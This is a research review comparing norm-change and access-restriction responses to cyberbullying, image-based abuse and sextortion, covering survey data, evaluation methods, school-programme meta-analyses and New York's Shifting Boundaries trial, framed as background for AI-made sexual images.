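# Changing Norms or Restricting Access: What Worked Against Cyberbullying, Image-Based Abuse and Sextortion, and What It Suggests for AI-Made Sexual Images

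## What were the earlier waves of abuse, and what was tried against them?

Phones, social networks and cheap cameras gave people new ways to hurt one another, and over about twenty years three kinds of harm became public problems. Cyberbullying came first, in the 2000s, as schoolchildren moved much of their social life online. Image-based abuse followed in the early 2010s, when the press began to write about "revenge porn". Sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, drew wide attention last. Governments, schools and companies had responded to all three before AI tools could make a clothed person in a photo appear naked. Some of their measures try to change what people regard as acceptable, and others try to make the abuse harder to commit.

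### Cyberbullying

Cyberbullying is deliberate, repeated harm that someone, usually a peer, does to another person through phones or online services. Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist and co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center in the United States, also described the harm as wilful and repeated in an interview with WestEd (2024), an education research organisation. Repetition is harder to judge online than in a playground, because one humiliating post can reach a whole school and stay online. If fifty pupils forward a post, a researcher has to decide whether to count it once or fifty times.

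Children are mostly cyberbullied by other children. Turkey's statistical institute found that 10.2% of children aged 6 to 17 had experienced cyberbullying, and 73.3% of those children identified friends or peers as the bullies, according to Habertürk's *TÜİK* (2026). The motives are familiar from school life, such as status in the group, retaliation or amusement. Because bully and victim often share a classroom, schools became the obvious place to respond.

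### Image-based abuse

Image-based abuse means taking, making or sharing a nude or sexual image of someone without consent, or threatening to share one. The term "revenge porn" is misleading because revenge is only one of the motives. Eaton and McGlynn (2020) reviewed 32 psychology papers on the sharing of such images and found a wide range of motives. Some men posted pictures to punish a partner for infidelity, and some abusers used pictures to control a partner during the relationship. A study of 77 busy websites that carried such images suggested other motives, namely sexual gratification and men's desire to prove their masculinity to other men. Most of the research found that women are victims more often than men and that men are offenders more often than women, usually in a current or former relationship, though at least one study found no gender gap among victims.

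The motive affects which responses might work. A man who posts a picture to hurt his former girlfriend already knows it will hurt her, so he would learn little from a lesson about harm. A boy who passes pictures around for status depends on his friends' approval, which a school might be able to change.

In a survey of adults in ten countries, 22.6% reported experiencing at least one form of image-based sexual abuse (*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, 2025).

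Rates were highest in Mexico and lowest in the European countries, and 13.9% of respondents had experienced at least two forms. In *Life impact following childhood Image-Based Sexual Abuse victimization* (2025), young adults described 4,205 incidents from their childhood and reported a significant or devastating effect on their adult life from 29% of them, according to its abstract. The researchers recruited extra participants from sexual and gender minorities, so the 29% figure may not be representative of any country's population.

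Strangers play a smaller part in online sexual abuse of children than public warnings suggest. In *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022) asked Americans aged 18 to 28 about online sexual abuse they experienced before turning 18. In most categories, the offenders were mainly dating partners, friends and acquaintances.

### Sextortion

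Sextortion is threatening to release sexual images of someone to get something from them. Offenders typically demand money, more images or sexual contact (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025, *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*). Every case is also image-based abuse, because that definition includes threats to share, so the same victim can appear in the statistics for both.

*Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 people in ten countries, of whom 14.5% had experienced a sextortion threat at least once and 4.8% said they had made one. The most common offender was a current or former partner. Partners may use the threat to make a victim stay in the relationship, give up custody of children or drop a protective court order, according to the researchers' article in Policing Insight.

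Financial sextortion, which dominates the news, involves a different kind of offender. Someone with a fake social media account persuades a teenager, usually a boy, to send a nude picture and then immediately demands money. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after this happened to them, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. These offenders are after money, and they have no classmates whose disapproval a school could use to deter them.

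### Two families of response

Norm change means altering what people think is acceptable or common, so that fewer want to commit the abuse and more step in against it. Its tools are school lessons, public campaigns and bystander training, which teaches witnesses how to intervene. Eaton and McGlynn describe research in which people who saw an intimate image they knew someone had shared without consent rarely defended the person in it. They hid their discomfort, and the sharer could take their silence for support.

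Minors surveyed by Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation, have become less likely to blame the victim when a nude is leaked. The share who put all or most of the blame on the person in the picture fell from 49% in 2019, when the surveys began, to 35% in 2025, according to Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). The survey doesn't identify the cause, and a child who stops blaming the victim may still forward the picture.

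Access restriction means making the abuse harder to commit or spread by limiting tools, platforms, accounts or content. Platforms take images down, police or hosting companies close sites, and services set minimum ages or limit what an account can do. Many takedowns rely on hash matching, which turns an image into a short code so that a platform can recognise copies without storing the image. NCMEC runs such a service for people whose pictures date from before they turned 18, and it received more than 130,000 requests in 2025.

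These measures can work without anyone agreeing with them, but only if they are hard to get around. Among the minors in Thorn's survey, 47% had used a service before they were old enough for it, and 63% of that group had lied about their age. Abuse can also be displaced, meaning it moves to another place, service or method when one closes. A platform can count every picture it removes without knowing whether copies exist elsewhere.

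Criminal law belongs partly to both families. The threat of punishment can deter even people who see nothing wrong with the act, depending on the penalty and their expected chance of being caught. Criminal law also declares the conduct wrong. Eaton and McGlynn emphasise this role, and argue that a law can provide a foundation for lessons and prevention work. If a law works by deterrence, its effect should depend on police and prosecutors using it. If it works by declaring a norm, attitudes should shift too, and behaviour might change with few prosecutions, though probably slowly.

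### Reports and prevalence

Report counts often don't show whether a measure reduced abuse. They record how often someone noticed abuse and told an authority, so they can rise because abuse rises, but also because victims speak up, companies search harder, or a new law requires companies to report what they find. Researchers can instead estimate prevalence, the share of people who experience or commit the abuse in a given period, by surveying a sample of people, including those who never told anyone.

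Reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline can rise without a matching rise in abuse. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the total. Reports of online enticement, a category that includes sextortion, rose 158% in a year, but a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, had just required companies to report enticement and child sex trafficking. Trafficking reports from platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes to the law. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) attributes most of the growth in CyberTipline reports over a decade to growth in the number of social media accounts.

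Counts can also be far too low. In an earlier survey of 1,631 sextortion victims, also titled *Sextortion*, only 16% had gone to the police. A campaign that persuaded half of all victims to report would roughly triple the police figures even if the number of cases stayed the same.

NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 the year before (NCMEC, 2026). In Thorn's 2025 survey, 6% of American teenagers said someone had threatened them with a sexual image, two points fewer than in 2023. Both trends could be right, because NCMEC counts reports of demands for money from all over the world, while Thorn asks American minors about demands of any kind. The fall in Thorn's figure is also weak evidence. The 2023 question included pictures of someone partly clothed or in a sexual pose, while the 2025 question covered only pictures of someone nude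 or mostly nude, so the narrower wording alone could have lowered the figure. With 657 teenagers in the sample, there is also a margin of error of nearly two points either way.

Surveys also have more serious problems. Thorn recruits children through parents on volunteer panels, so it may miss those who hide the most from their parents. In 2024, about 10% of its respondents said they had ever shared someone else's nude without that person's knowledge. In 2025, 3% said so. A change in behavior can hardly explain a drop that large, because the question covers a lifetime and only about one-ninth of the 9-to-17 age group is replaced each year. The mix of children who answered, or how candidly they answered, must have changed.

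The period a survey asks about matters as much. More than 30% of American teenagers had experienced cyberbullying in the previous 30 days, and more than 58% at some point in their lives, according to ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, which cites 2025 research by the Cyberbullying Research Center. Comparing these figures with the Turkish 10.2% is a poor guide to which country has the worse problem, because the ages and questions differ. A change within one survey that keeps its wording and sampling fixed is more informative than any comparison of levels between surveys.

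### How an effect can be known

Even good data on prevalence only let researchers compare how common abuse was before and after an intervention. It is harder to work out what would have happened without it, and researchers have three main ways to do that.

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the intervention, for example by giving an anti-bullying course to 40 of 80 schools. With enough schools, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the course, so any later difference greater than chance would produce is the effect of the course. The trial can still mislead if it uses a bad outcome measure. If the course teaches pupils to report bullying and the researchers count reports, the count can rise even as bullying falls, and a successful course can look like a failure.

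Nobody assigns laws by lot. Difference-in-differences compares the change where a measure applied with the change where it did not. Suppose that state A introduces a measure, that states B, C and D do not, and that surveys in each state give these invented yearly rates of abuse:

| | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (has the measure) | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| State B | 13% | 12% | 11% |
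| State C | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| State D | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Half C, half D | 9% | 10% | 9.5% |

State A's rate fell by two points after the measure. State B's fell by one point without it, so the estimated effect is a fall of one point. This estimate is valid only if A would otherwise have followed the same path as B, which is doubtful because the first two columns show A's rate rising while B's was already falling.

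Synthetic control deals with this by comparing the affected state with a weighted mix of unaffected states that matches its past. Here, half of C and half of D reproduces A's 9% and 10% exactly. In the year after the measure, the mix is at 9.5% and A is at 8%, so the estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 points. A real study needs to match many more than two years. Researchers also run the same procedure on states that had no measure, and if they find gaps of 1.5 points there too, the result for A is little evidence of an effect.

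Displacement can bias both methods. If abusers respond to the measure in A by moving to B, the rate in B goes up, and the measure looks more effective than it was.

### How thin the evidence is

*Building safer digital spaces* (Evans, Hadd and colleagues, 2025), from Emory University, is the most useful review so far. The team looked for every trial, quasi-experiment or systematic review of a measure against technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which includes image-based abuse, sextortion, online harassment, stalking and hate speech. A quasi-experiment, such as a difference-in-differences study, compares groups that were not randomly assigned. The team screened 9,112 abstracts and included 37 studies, 27 of them randomised trials. They excluded studies that dealt only with cyberbullying, including 138 at the final stage, partly because so many reviews already cover that field. Cyberbullying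 is much better studied, so the shortage of evidence concerns sexual and gender-based abuse.

The search included sextortion by name but found no studies of it. One study measured "cyber sexual abuse", and the people who received its intervention did worse than the comparison group. Abuse between dating partners had the most studies. Of the eight that measured whether people committed it, one found a benefit, six found no effect and one found harm. Results were better for behaviour involving child sexual abuse material (images or videos that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child), with three of five studies finding a benefit.

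Studies that found no effect may have missed a real benefit, as small trials easily can. Only 37% of the studies reported a power analysis, which calculates whether a sample is large enough to detect an effect. There is also some reason to doubt the benefits that were reported. Ten studies measured outcomes immediately after the intervention, nine measured them a month later, and none followed people for longer than a year. Fewer than half of the randomised trials explained how they had randomised. Evans and colleagues also suspect publication bias, the tendency of journals to print results that confirm a hypothesis, because so few of the studies found harm.

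Very few of the 37 studies examined a change of policy. Lessons and warning messages have been tested in trials because researchers can randomly assign pupils or website visitors. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to pass a law or close a site, so evidence on laws, closures and age limits has to come mostly from before-and-after comparisons with other places, where anyone has made them.

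## Do lessons and campaigns change what people do?

Most trials of lessons concern cyberbullying, and on average the lessons reduce it slightly. Lessons about nude images have been studied much less. The better-designed trials found changes in what young people thought or intended, but no study has shown convincingly that fewer of them went on to share someone's nude image.

### How the programmes are meant to work

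*Effects of Intervention Program Prev@cib on Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying* (Ortega-Barón, Buelga and colleagues, 2019) describes a Spanish secondary-school course of ten one-hour sessions spread over a school year. Four sessions explain the forms and risks of cyberbullying, along with sexting (sending sexual messages or pictures) and grooming (an adult winning a child's trust for sexual purposes). Two cover the harm to victims, and the last four cover how pupils can help stop cyberbullying. Of the interventions covered by the American Institutes for Research's *Effective Interventions That Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization* (2022), 80% trained practical skills and about two thirds used videos or other multimedia.

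A course like this is based on several ideas about why pupils bully, and any of them could be wrong for a particular pupil. Telling a pupil that passing on a classmate's nude can be a crime, or how long the picture can circulate, might be enough to stop him if he didn't know, but it would do little if he did.

Empathy lessons address the fact that a screen hides the victim's reaction. Without facial expressions or tone of voice, a remark that the sender finds funny can hurt the person who receives it, as Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences*. Teachers use films, role play and discussion to show students how victims react.

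Other lessons try to correct pupils' beliefs about how their peers behave. If a class thinks that nearly everyone sends nudes, a girl who refuses feels like the odd one out. In an anonymous survey of British teenagers by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, only 17% of those aged 15 and over had shared a nude. A teacher can use that figure to show the class that refusing is normal. The method works only if the true figure is low and the class believes it, so it could backfire in a school where sending nudes is common.

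Bystander training is for pupils who see abuse happen. Because their silence can look like approval, courses teach them specific ways to respond, such as comforting the victim, telling an adult or refusing to pass a message on.

### What cyberbullying courses achieve

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to combine the trials' results into one average. Publication bias can inflate such an average, so Polanin and his colleagues searched for unpublished work and emailed 600 researchers to ask whether they had measured cyberbullying without reporting it. Seventy-five replied, which produced three more studies.

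One review pooled 44 studies that measured cyberbullying others (perpetration) and 39 that measured being cyberbullied (victimisation). The average effects were g = −0.19 for perpetration and g = −0.13 for victimisation, both small by conventional standards. Here g is the difference between the average scores of pupils who took a course and pupils who did not, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. A later version of the review, with 50 studies and 45,371 participants, gives −0.18 and −0.13, according to the American Institutes for Research's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration*.

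These effects are easier to judge as numbers of pupils. In a survey by the US National Center for Education Statistics, 15% of students aged 12 to 18 had been cyberbullied. Suppose the same share of a school's pupils would be victims without a course, and that scores follow a bell curve. The victims are then the pupils who score more than 1.04 standard deviations above the average. If a course lowers everyone's score by 0.13 standard deviations, that cut-off is 1.17 above the new average, and about 12 pupils in a hundred still exceed it. The course therefore protects about three pupils in a hundred, or nearly 30 in a school of 1,000, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows for anything from one to four in a hundred. Where cyberbullying is more common, the same effect protects more pupils, so 30 victims in a hundred would become about 26.

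Gaffney, Farrington and colleagues (2019), in *Are cyberbullying intervention and prevention programs effective?*, reached a similar result by a different method. They pooled 18 effects on perpetration and 19 on victimisation from 26 evaluations, and estimated that programmes cut perpetration by 10% to 15% and victimisation by about 14%. If 15 pupils in a hundred are victims, a 14% cut means about two fewer. The randomised trials showed larger effects than the studies with weaker designs, which is reassuring because one would normally suspect weaker designs of overstating a programme's effect.

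Readers can easily overestimate the effects of school bullying programmes because some reviews report them as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm*, a review of research on bullying and mental health, warns against treating these as percentage-point reductions. If 15 in 100 pupils are victims to begin with, an odds ratio of 1.24 in favour of a programme means between two and three fewer victims per 100 pupils, not 24 fewer. Researchers could make the effects clearer by publishing how many pupils were victims before and after, but they seldom do. *Categorical Data in the Evaluation of School-Based Cyberbullying Prevention Programs* (Antivilo-Bruna and Patino-Alonso, 2026) found that most of the studies it examined compared average scores instead.

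It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Polanin and colleagues found an effect on perpetration of −0.18 both straight after the course and at later follow-up. The effect on victimisation was −0.14 straight after the course and −0.11 later. The effects seem to persist, but only eight studies measured them later, compared with 42 that measured perpetration and 36 that measured victimisation straight after the course. Those eight are perhaps untypical, since a team that returns months later may have run a better programme. The average gap between measurements was 22 weeks, and only three of the studies spanned two years, so there is almost no evidence on whether a course at 12 still helps at 15.

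Programmes also vary a lot in how well they work. Polanin and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.06 in the true effects on perpetration across studies. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average, roughly one programme in five has no effect on perpetration or increases it. A school would therefore do well to ask about the particular course. A programme called EMOTIC had the largest effects in the review, but they come from one study that did not assign pupils at random. Cyberprogram 2.0, which came second on perpetration, looks like the safer choice because it has two randomised evaluations.

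This review is weak evidence that programmes designed for cyberbullying reduce it more than general anti-bullying programmes do, although the National Institute of Justice, the American agency that paid for the work, tells schools that they do. The effects on perpetration were −0.20 for the specific programmes and −0.15 for the general ones. The confidence interval for the second figure just reached zero, so only the first was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. When Polanin and colleagues tested the difference directly, the p-value was 0.61, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about six times in ten if the two kinds worked equally well. The specific programmes did have a clear advantage against face-to-face bullying (−0.26 against −0.02), which is odd and may reflect which schools and pupils took part.

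Newer reviews have not changed the picture much. Kasturiratna and colleagues looked at 11 meta-analyses of anti-cyberbullying programmes, including some for parents, and every one linked taking part with less victimisation. The typical correlation was −0.07 (a g of about −0.14). The 11 meta-analyses draw partly on the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Shi, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *School-Based Intervention on Cyberbullying-Related Outcomes*, included only randomised trials, 44 in all from 15 countries, and also found small reductions in both perpetration and victimisation. Courses totalling at least five hours worked better. *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* (2025), another meta-analysis, also stresses the amount of teaching, along with the quality of the study.

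Shi and colleagues nevertheless rated the certainty of their evidence as low to very low, and Antivilo-Bruna and Patino-Alonso still see little conclusive evidence that the programmes work. The American Institutes for Research is more confident, telling schools that using programmes with significant results will reduce cyberbullying. The evidence supports a position between these views, because reviews repeatedly find a small average benefit that is hard to attribute to chance, but a particular school can't count on getting it.

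Shi and colleagues also found that pupils knew more after the courses and reported less cyberbullying, but their attitudes and their willingness to help as bystanders hardly changed. This is awkward for the theory behind the courses. Perhaps knowledge is enough, because a pupil who learns that the police can trace an account will be careful whatever he thinks of his victim. Some of the improvement may also be in what pupils report rather than what they do, since after ten hours on the wrongs of cyberbullying a pupil may be slower to admit to it on a questionnaire. A course may also have the opposite effect on reporting by teaching victims to recognise as bullying what they used to shrug off, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

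### Lessons about nude images

Questionnaires can mislead about what pupils have done, and they are an even weaker guide to what they will do. Most research on nude images goes no further than asking pupils what they will do.

*Effectiveness of a Theory-Based Digital Animated Video Intervention* (2023) reports on a trial in Malaysia with 300 students from 12 diploma programmes. The researchers randomly assigned each programme either to watch five animated videos about sexting or to wait. The videos build on the idea that young people don't plan much of their risky behaviour but drift into it when the occasion arises, partly because of their image of the kind of person who does such things. The researchers therefore asked separately about intention (whether students planned to sext) and willingness (whether they would do it if the situation came up). Over three months, the students who had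 seen the videos scored lower than the others by 0.40 standard deviations on willingness and 0.23 on intention. Their beliefs about other people's views of sexting changed least, by 0.18.

These effects are larger than those of the cyberbullying courses on behaviour, as one would expect, since saying "I wouldn't" is easier than changing what you do. The researchers did not measure whether anyone sexted less. The videos also discouraged all sexting, including between willing adults, so a fall in sexting would not in itself have been a fall in abuse.

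Dutch researchers measured both intention and behaviour in a trial of a programme against sexual harassment among pupils aged 12 to 16. Harassment ranged from unwanted remarks and sexual pictures to physical force. Teenage actors performed a half-hour play and led a discussion of it, and outside instructors then gave three long lessons on resisting pressure and respecting a refusal. The researchers randomly assigned 28 schools to have the programme or not, but three of the schools without it dropped out before the start. Just after the programme, pupils who had taken part reported less intention to harass and more confidence in saying no. Six months later, the difference in intention had disappeared. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much they had harassed others or been harassed. The one remaining gain was in pupils' sense that those around them supported refusing, which had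 fallen slightly among those who took part and much more among the others.

The trial was too small to show that the programme failed. About 620 pupils answered the final questionnaire, and 29% of pupils had admitted to some harassment at the start. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points between the groups, so the trial could not have detected a benefit of three pupils in a hundred, the size that cyberbullying courses achieve. It does show that a drop in intention straight after a course is a poor predictor of what pupils will report six months later.

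The one study that claims a lasting fall in the behaviour comes from Greece. *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents* (Touloupis, 2024) tested a version of TABBY, a European programme against cyberbullying, adapted for pupils of about 15 in nine Athens schools. Their teachers spent eight hours over four weeks on the difference between consensual and non-consensual sexting, gender stereotypes, the law, and healthy ways of dealing with sexual thoughts. They also showed a film in which people spread half-naked pictures of a schoolgirl. The 131 pupils who took the course reported less non-consensual sending, receiving and forwarding than the 149 who did not, both straight afterwards and six months later.

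There are good reasons to doubt this result. Touloupis reports that the course accounts for 38% to 45% of the relevant variation in pupils' answers, which would be a very large effect for eight hours of teaching, but the test statistics in the same paper imply 4% to 8%. He also does not explain how he divided the pupils into the two groups, so they may have differed from the start in ways the questionnaire did not measure.

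The timing is a bigger problem, because the questionnaire asked each time about the previous year. Pupils answered in October 2022 and again in mid-December, so the two periods overlapped by about ten months. Even if every pupil had stopped in November, honest answers would barely have changed. The early drop must come mostly from changes in what pupils remembered, were ready to admit or regarded as sexting. The questions about sending and forwarding also covered only cases where pupils did it to make someone feel bad or embarrassed, so a boy who passed a picture round to impress his friends could truthfully answer "never".

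England has come closer to a proper test but has not carried one out. The National Crime Agency's child protection education team wrote "Send me a pic?", a set of lessons on nude images for pupils aged 11 to 14. In 2019 the agency commissioned NatCen, a social research institute, to assess whether a full randomised trial was feasible. NatCen observed lessons, interviewed teachers, held discussions with pupils, gave out questionnaires before and after the lessons, and designed the trial. This pilot was too small to estimate how the lessons affect behaviour.

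Recruiting schools is a large part of the difficulty. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a British charity that gets child sexual abuse material taken off the web, invited four schools and youth groups that had already helped with its Think Before You Share campaign to take part in the evaluation. Only one did, and the others said they lacked the time and resources. The evaluators recruited most of their 1,347 respondents through a market research company.

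The campaign ran for six weeks in the summer of 2024 and appeared on social media screens 122 million times. About 29% of the teenagers and adults surveyed remembered it. The evaluators could have compared people who had seen the campaign with people who had missed it, but they showed everyone the campaign material before asking the questions, which ruled out that comparison. Respondents liked the campaign, and nine in ten said they knew that it was illegal for children to send each other explicit photos, but they had just been looking at a campaign on the subject. Some survey statements, such as that because of the campaign they would think before sharing other people's images, also strongly suggested the expected answer. The evaluation therefore shows that teenagers will watch the material and understand it, but not whether the campaign stopped anyone from sharing a picture.

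### The argument over "don't send nudes"

Many lessons and campaigns warn people that if they take a sexual picture of themselves, it could spread and they won't get it back. Critics say that this blames the victim. A girl who sends a picture to her boyfriend has trusted him, and if he shows it to his friends, the wrong is his. A lesson that dwells on her mistake doesn't teach boys that sharing the picture is wrong. It may also encourage the class to blame her when the picture gets out, which 35% of the American minors in Thorn's 2025 survey were still inclined to do. It is a plausible conjecture that she would also find it harder to ask a teacher for help, since she would have to admit to doing what the school told her not to do.

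Enough adolescents forward sexts without consent to justify giving them their own lessons, in addition to lessons for senders. Touloupis cites reviews in which almost 15% of adolescents had sent a sext and about 9% had forwarded one without consent.

Researchers working with Internet Matters reviewed existing campaigns and picked out eight recurring messages, which Reeves (2023) lists in *Internet Matters x Nominet research*. These include negative consequences, resisting pressure, healthy relationships and the behaviour of perpetrators. The researchers then held repeated discussions with 58 girls and 53 boys about what they thought of the messages, according to Internet Matters' *Report reveals 1 in 7 teens have experienced abuse* (2024).

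Girls generally disliked warnings about the consequences of sharing, and anything they found simplistic. Every group of girls described constant pressure to send pictures. Some came from adult strangers, but much came from boys who treated it as a joke or a competition, and the girls wanted someone to tell those boys that it was neither cool nor funny. The boys had seldom faced pressure to send pictures of themselves, but they felt that older boys expected them to get girls' pictures and pass them round. "You feel like you have to follow the older boys to be accepted," said one boy aged between 11 and 13. Boys also highly valued plain, unsensational information about the law and what happens to people who pressure others.

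The girls objected to hearing about consequences as potential victims, while the boys wanted to hear about them as potential offenders. On this evidence, both would be content with a lesson that explains to boys the legal consequences of sharing a girl's picture. Both also thought it useful to learn early in secondary school, before the pressure begins, that pressure for nudes has no place in a healthy relationship.

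The children's complaints about how schools teach the subject may matter as much as the wording of the messages. Some had never had a lesson on it, and others said their teachers rushed through it out of awkwardness. Girls did not want to speak in front of boys who might tease them. Internet Matters' *Preventing 'self-generated' child sexual abuse* reports that when researchers tried a single-sex lesson, the children liked the smaller groups and the discussion. They also liked an interactive game and a phone prompt that appears before an image is sent. If children find a lesson boring or insulting, that is a good reason to drop it, but the opinions of 111 children don't show whether a message or prompt changes behaviour, which still needs testing.

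There is still a good case for teaching caution. Lessons on respect can reach classmates, but they do nothing about financial sextortion by strangers, which has prompted separate warnings. Children's ages are another reason to teach it. In 2023, 92% of the child sexual abuse content that the Internet Watch Foundation removed from webpages included "self-generated" images, made without the abuser in the room. Some of those children had shared a picture with someone their own age, and others had acted under pressure or after grooming. Those aged 11 to 13 appeared most often. Telling an 11-year-old not to send such pictures is ordinary protective advice, like telling her not to get into a stranger's car, and it doesn't imply that she would be to blame if someone deceived her.

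The younger children in the panels seemed to want that firmness. When the researchers showed them the message that a leaked picture is not the end of the world, the children thought it played down something serious. Older teenagers preferred practical advice on where to get help, and one girl wanted schools to teach those who would send pictures anyway how to do it more safely. A single message is unlikely to suit everyone from 11 to 17.

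Warnings also have to be credible. In the Internet Matters survey, most teenagers who had shared a nude said the picture had caused them no direct harm. A teacher who predicts disaster contradicts what many pupils have seen happen to their friends, and they may ignore the rest of the lesson. The teenagers may be too optimistic, because the Internet Watch Foundation often finds that others have misused such images, and the person in the picture may never hear of it. An honest warning would say that most senders notice no harm, but that those who do can't undo it.

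However they are worded, lessons in caution protect only people who have a choice. A lesson about sending pictures does not help someone whose partner filmed her secretly, because she had no decision to make.

A school can use both approaches. Think Before You Share told teenagers to think before sending their own pictures, not to share other people's, and to challenge friends who did. The Greek lessons covered consent and the forwarding of a girl's pictures in the same course. But a comparison of the two approaches is missing, and Internet Matters itself notes the lack of evidence on what deters children from sharing. A researcher could give some classes a warning for senders and others a warning for forwarders. Some months later, the researcher could ask both groups whether they had passed on a picture and, if someone had passed on theirs, whether they had told an adult.

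### Whether witnesses step in

Eaton and McGlynn found that people who see a leaked picture of someone they know rarely defend that person, so it makes sense to train bystanders. So far there is little sign that such training works online. *A Meta-Analysis of School-Based Cyberbullying Prevention Programs' Impact on Cyber-Bystander Behavior* (Torgal and colleagues, 2021) found only nine eligible studies of whether school programmes make pupils more likely to intervene in cyberbullying. The average effect was g = 0.29 toward more intervention. This is larger than any of the effects on cyberbullying itself, but the true value could lie anywhere between −0.03 and 0.61. Programmes that tried to arouse empathy seemed to do better, but nine studies are too few to compare types of programme reliably.

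*Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026), the latest review, goes further by examining whether training witnesses reduces bullying. It covers 23 studies of school programmes with a bystander component. Face-to-face bullying fell by about a quarter, and the share of pupils who suffered it fell by more than a third, although the second estimate is very imprecise. For cyberbullying, the researchers could pool only two studies, with 14,101 participants. The average was a 7% reduction, but the data fit a 39% fall about as well as a 40% rise. Fourteen of the 23 studies did not follow up with pupils after the first measurement.

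Bezerra and colleagues also found no detectable change in how often pupils defended a victim or asked an adult for help. If witnesses behaved as before, they probably didn't cause the falls in face-to-face bullying. Two of the three studies behind each fall evaluated KiVa, a Finnish programme that works across the whole school and also deals with individual cases, so something other than the witnesses may have caused them. Trials comparing lessons with and without rules and supervision could test whether lessons need them. The questionnaires may also have missed some defending, since a pupil who quietly messages a victim after school may not think of it as intervening.

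Online witnesses are in a different position, because they may be alone when they see a post and can't tell what the rest of the audience thinks of it. Chen, Lin and colleagues, who compared bystander programmes for bullying and cyberbullying, argue that training should address what is particular to each setting as well as what they share. With pictures, being online might make it easier to act. A pupil who receives a forwarded nude can delete it without confronting anybody, which takes less courage than standing up to a bully in a corridor. Whether training makes pupils do so is an open question. *Bystander Intervention in Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2025), a survey of the research, suggests that witnesses can do a great deal to prevent or limit the harm, but it found few empirical studies of them.

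## Do schools do better when they combine rules, supervision and teaching?

Schools probably do better with rules and supervision than with lessons alone, but it is much less clear that adding lessons to them helps. The best evidence is a randomised trial in New York, where lessons alone had no detectable effect on sexual harassment or violence, while stay-away orders and better-placed staff seemed to reduce both. That trial dealt almost entirely with in-person behaviour between pupils. Most of the evidence on whole-school measures against online abuse comes from American state laws that require schools to have a bullying policy. Bullying seems to have fallen by a percentage point or two after states passed these laws, though researchers disagree about how accurately pupils' answers reflect what happened to them.

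### A trial that separated lessons from rules

*Shifting Boundaries* (Taylor, Stein and colleagues, 2011) tested a programme of the same name, meant to reduce dating violence and sexual harassment, in 30 public middle schools in New York City in the 2009–10 school year. The researchers randomly divided the schools into four groups. Six schools gave lessons only, eight changed how they ran the building, seven did both, and nine carried on as usual. About 2,650 pupils in 117 classes, nearly all aged 11 to 13, answered questionnaires before the programme, straight after it and six months later.

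The six lessons were much like those in cyberbullying courses and covered the law, the penalties for abusers, gender roles, personal boundaries and what witnesses can do. The building measures ran over the same six to ten weeks. Pupils marked where they felt unsafe on a plan of the school, and principals used these "hot spot" maps to decide where to post teachers and security staff. Staff could also issue temporary orders barring a pupil from going near someone they had harassed. Posters described abuse and urged pupils to report it.

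The table gives the main differences between the programme schools and those that carried on as usual, six months after the programme. "None" means no statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Lessons only | Building measures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often pupils suffered sexual harassment | None | −31% | −26% |
| Odds of suffering any sexual harassment | None | +107% | None |
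| How often pupils harassed others | None | −34% | None |
| Odds of suffering sexual violence from a peer | None | −34% | −34% |
| Odds of committing sexual violence against a peer | None | −47% | −48% |
| Odds of suffering sexual violence from a dating partner | None | −50% | None |

The cut in the odds again overstates the fall in the number of victims. In a later trial, 18% of pupils had ever suffered sexual violence from a peer. If the same share would suffer it without the programme, lowering the odds by 34% would reduce the number of victims from 18 in 100 pupils to about 13, a fall of about 30%.

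Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The researchers took 16 measures of behaviour at two times and compared three groups of schools with the untreated ones, which makes 96 comparisons. Chance alone would make about five of them look significant. They found 26, of which 22 were improvements, and none was in the schools that had only lessons. Any single figure in the table could still be a fluke, and with so few schools the statistical method they used tends to make results look more certain than they are. Another 12 schools completed only the first questionnaire, mostly because they had lost the staff who were to run the programme to budget cuts. These schools looked similar to those that stayed.

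The four results in the wrong direction all came from schools with building measures only, and the 107% rise in the table is the hardest to explain. If half the pupils would otherwise have suffered some harassment, that rise means two thirds did. But the total number of incidents fell by 31%, so the average victim must have suffered only about half as many as without the programme. Taylor and colleagues think the rise is probably spurious. In the journal version of the study, *Shifting Boundaries* (2013), they suggest that the programme made pupils better at recognising harassment, or that older pupils outside the programme were responsible for some of it. Neither explanation is fully convincing. The questionnaire listed specific acts, such as sexual jokes or blocking someone's way, so pupils could report them without knowing what counts as harassment. And two of the four results concerned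 violence that pupils admitted committing, which the behaviour of older pupils can't explain.

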